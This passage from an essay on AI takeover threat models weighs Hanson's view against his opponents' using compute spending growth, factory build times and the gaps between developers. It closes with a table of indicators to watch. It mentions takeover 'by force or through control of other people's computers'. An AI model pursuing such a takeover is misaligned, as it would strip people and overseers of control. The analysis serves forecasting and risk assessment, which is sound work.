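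Growth in AI's own supply chain is still far from that. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's June newsletter. That means spending has doubled about every 19 months in the part of the economy with perhaps the strongest reason to hurry. Even so, demand for AI output has been growing much faster than supply. A new chip factory usually takes two years or more to build, and Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that chip production or power grid expansion could be the real limit on AI progress.

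With a 19-month doubling time, a lead of a few months is much too short to matter. A company with a seven-month lead would grow by about 29% before its rival caught up. A takeover through economic growth would therefore need much faster factory growth or a much longer lead. Slow construction would protect less against a takeover by force or through control of other people's computers.

### What would change the odds

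Hanson's view implies that the gaps between developers should shorten as research speeds up. If research is now twice as fast as it was in 2025 and gaps shrink in proportion, the open-weight gap would fall from the three months measured that year to about six weeks.

| What to watch | Would favour Hanson | Would favour his opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between closed and open-weight models | Falls to about six weeks | Stays at four months or widens while research speeds up |
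| AI's effect on research | Several companies speed up by similar amounts | One company speeds up much more than the rest |
| The best models | Companies sell them soon after training | A company keeps them for its own use for many months |
| Chips | Several companies and countries have similar amounts | One company or government controls most of them |
| Factories and robots | Take years to double until rivals have similar AI | Double within months while one company is still ahead |

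Some of this evidence is public, but outsiders can't easily see how good a company's internal models are or how fast its research is going. METR needed months of access to make a rough estimate for one company, and could publish only part of what it found. Comparable studies of OpenAI and Google would help show whether all the leaders are speeding up together. A rapid build-up of factories would be much harder to hide, but by the time it became obvious, the company might already have led in AI for months.
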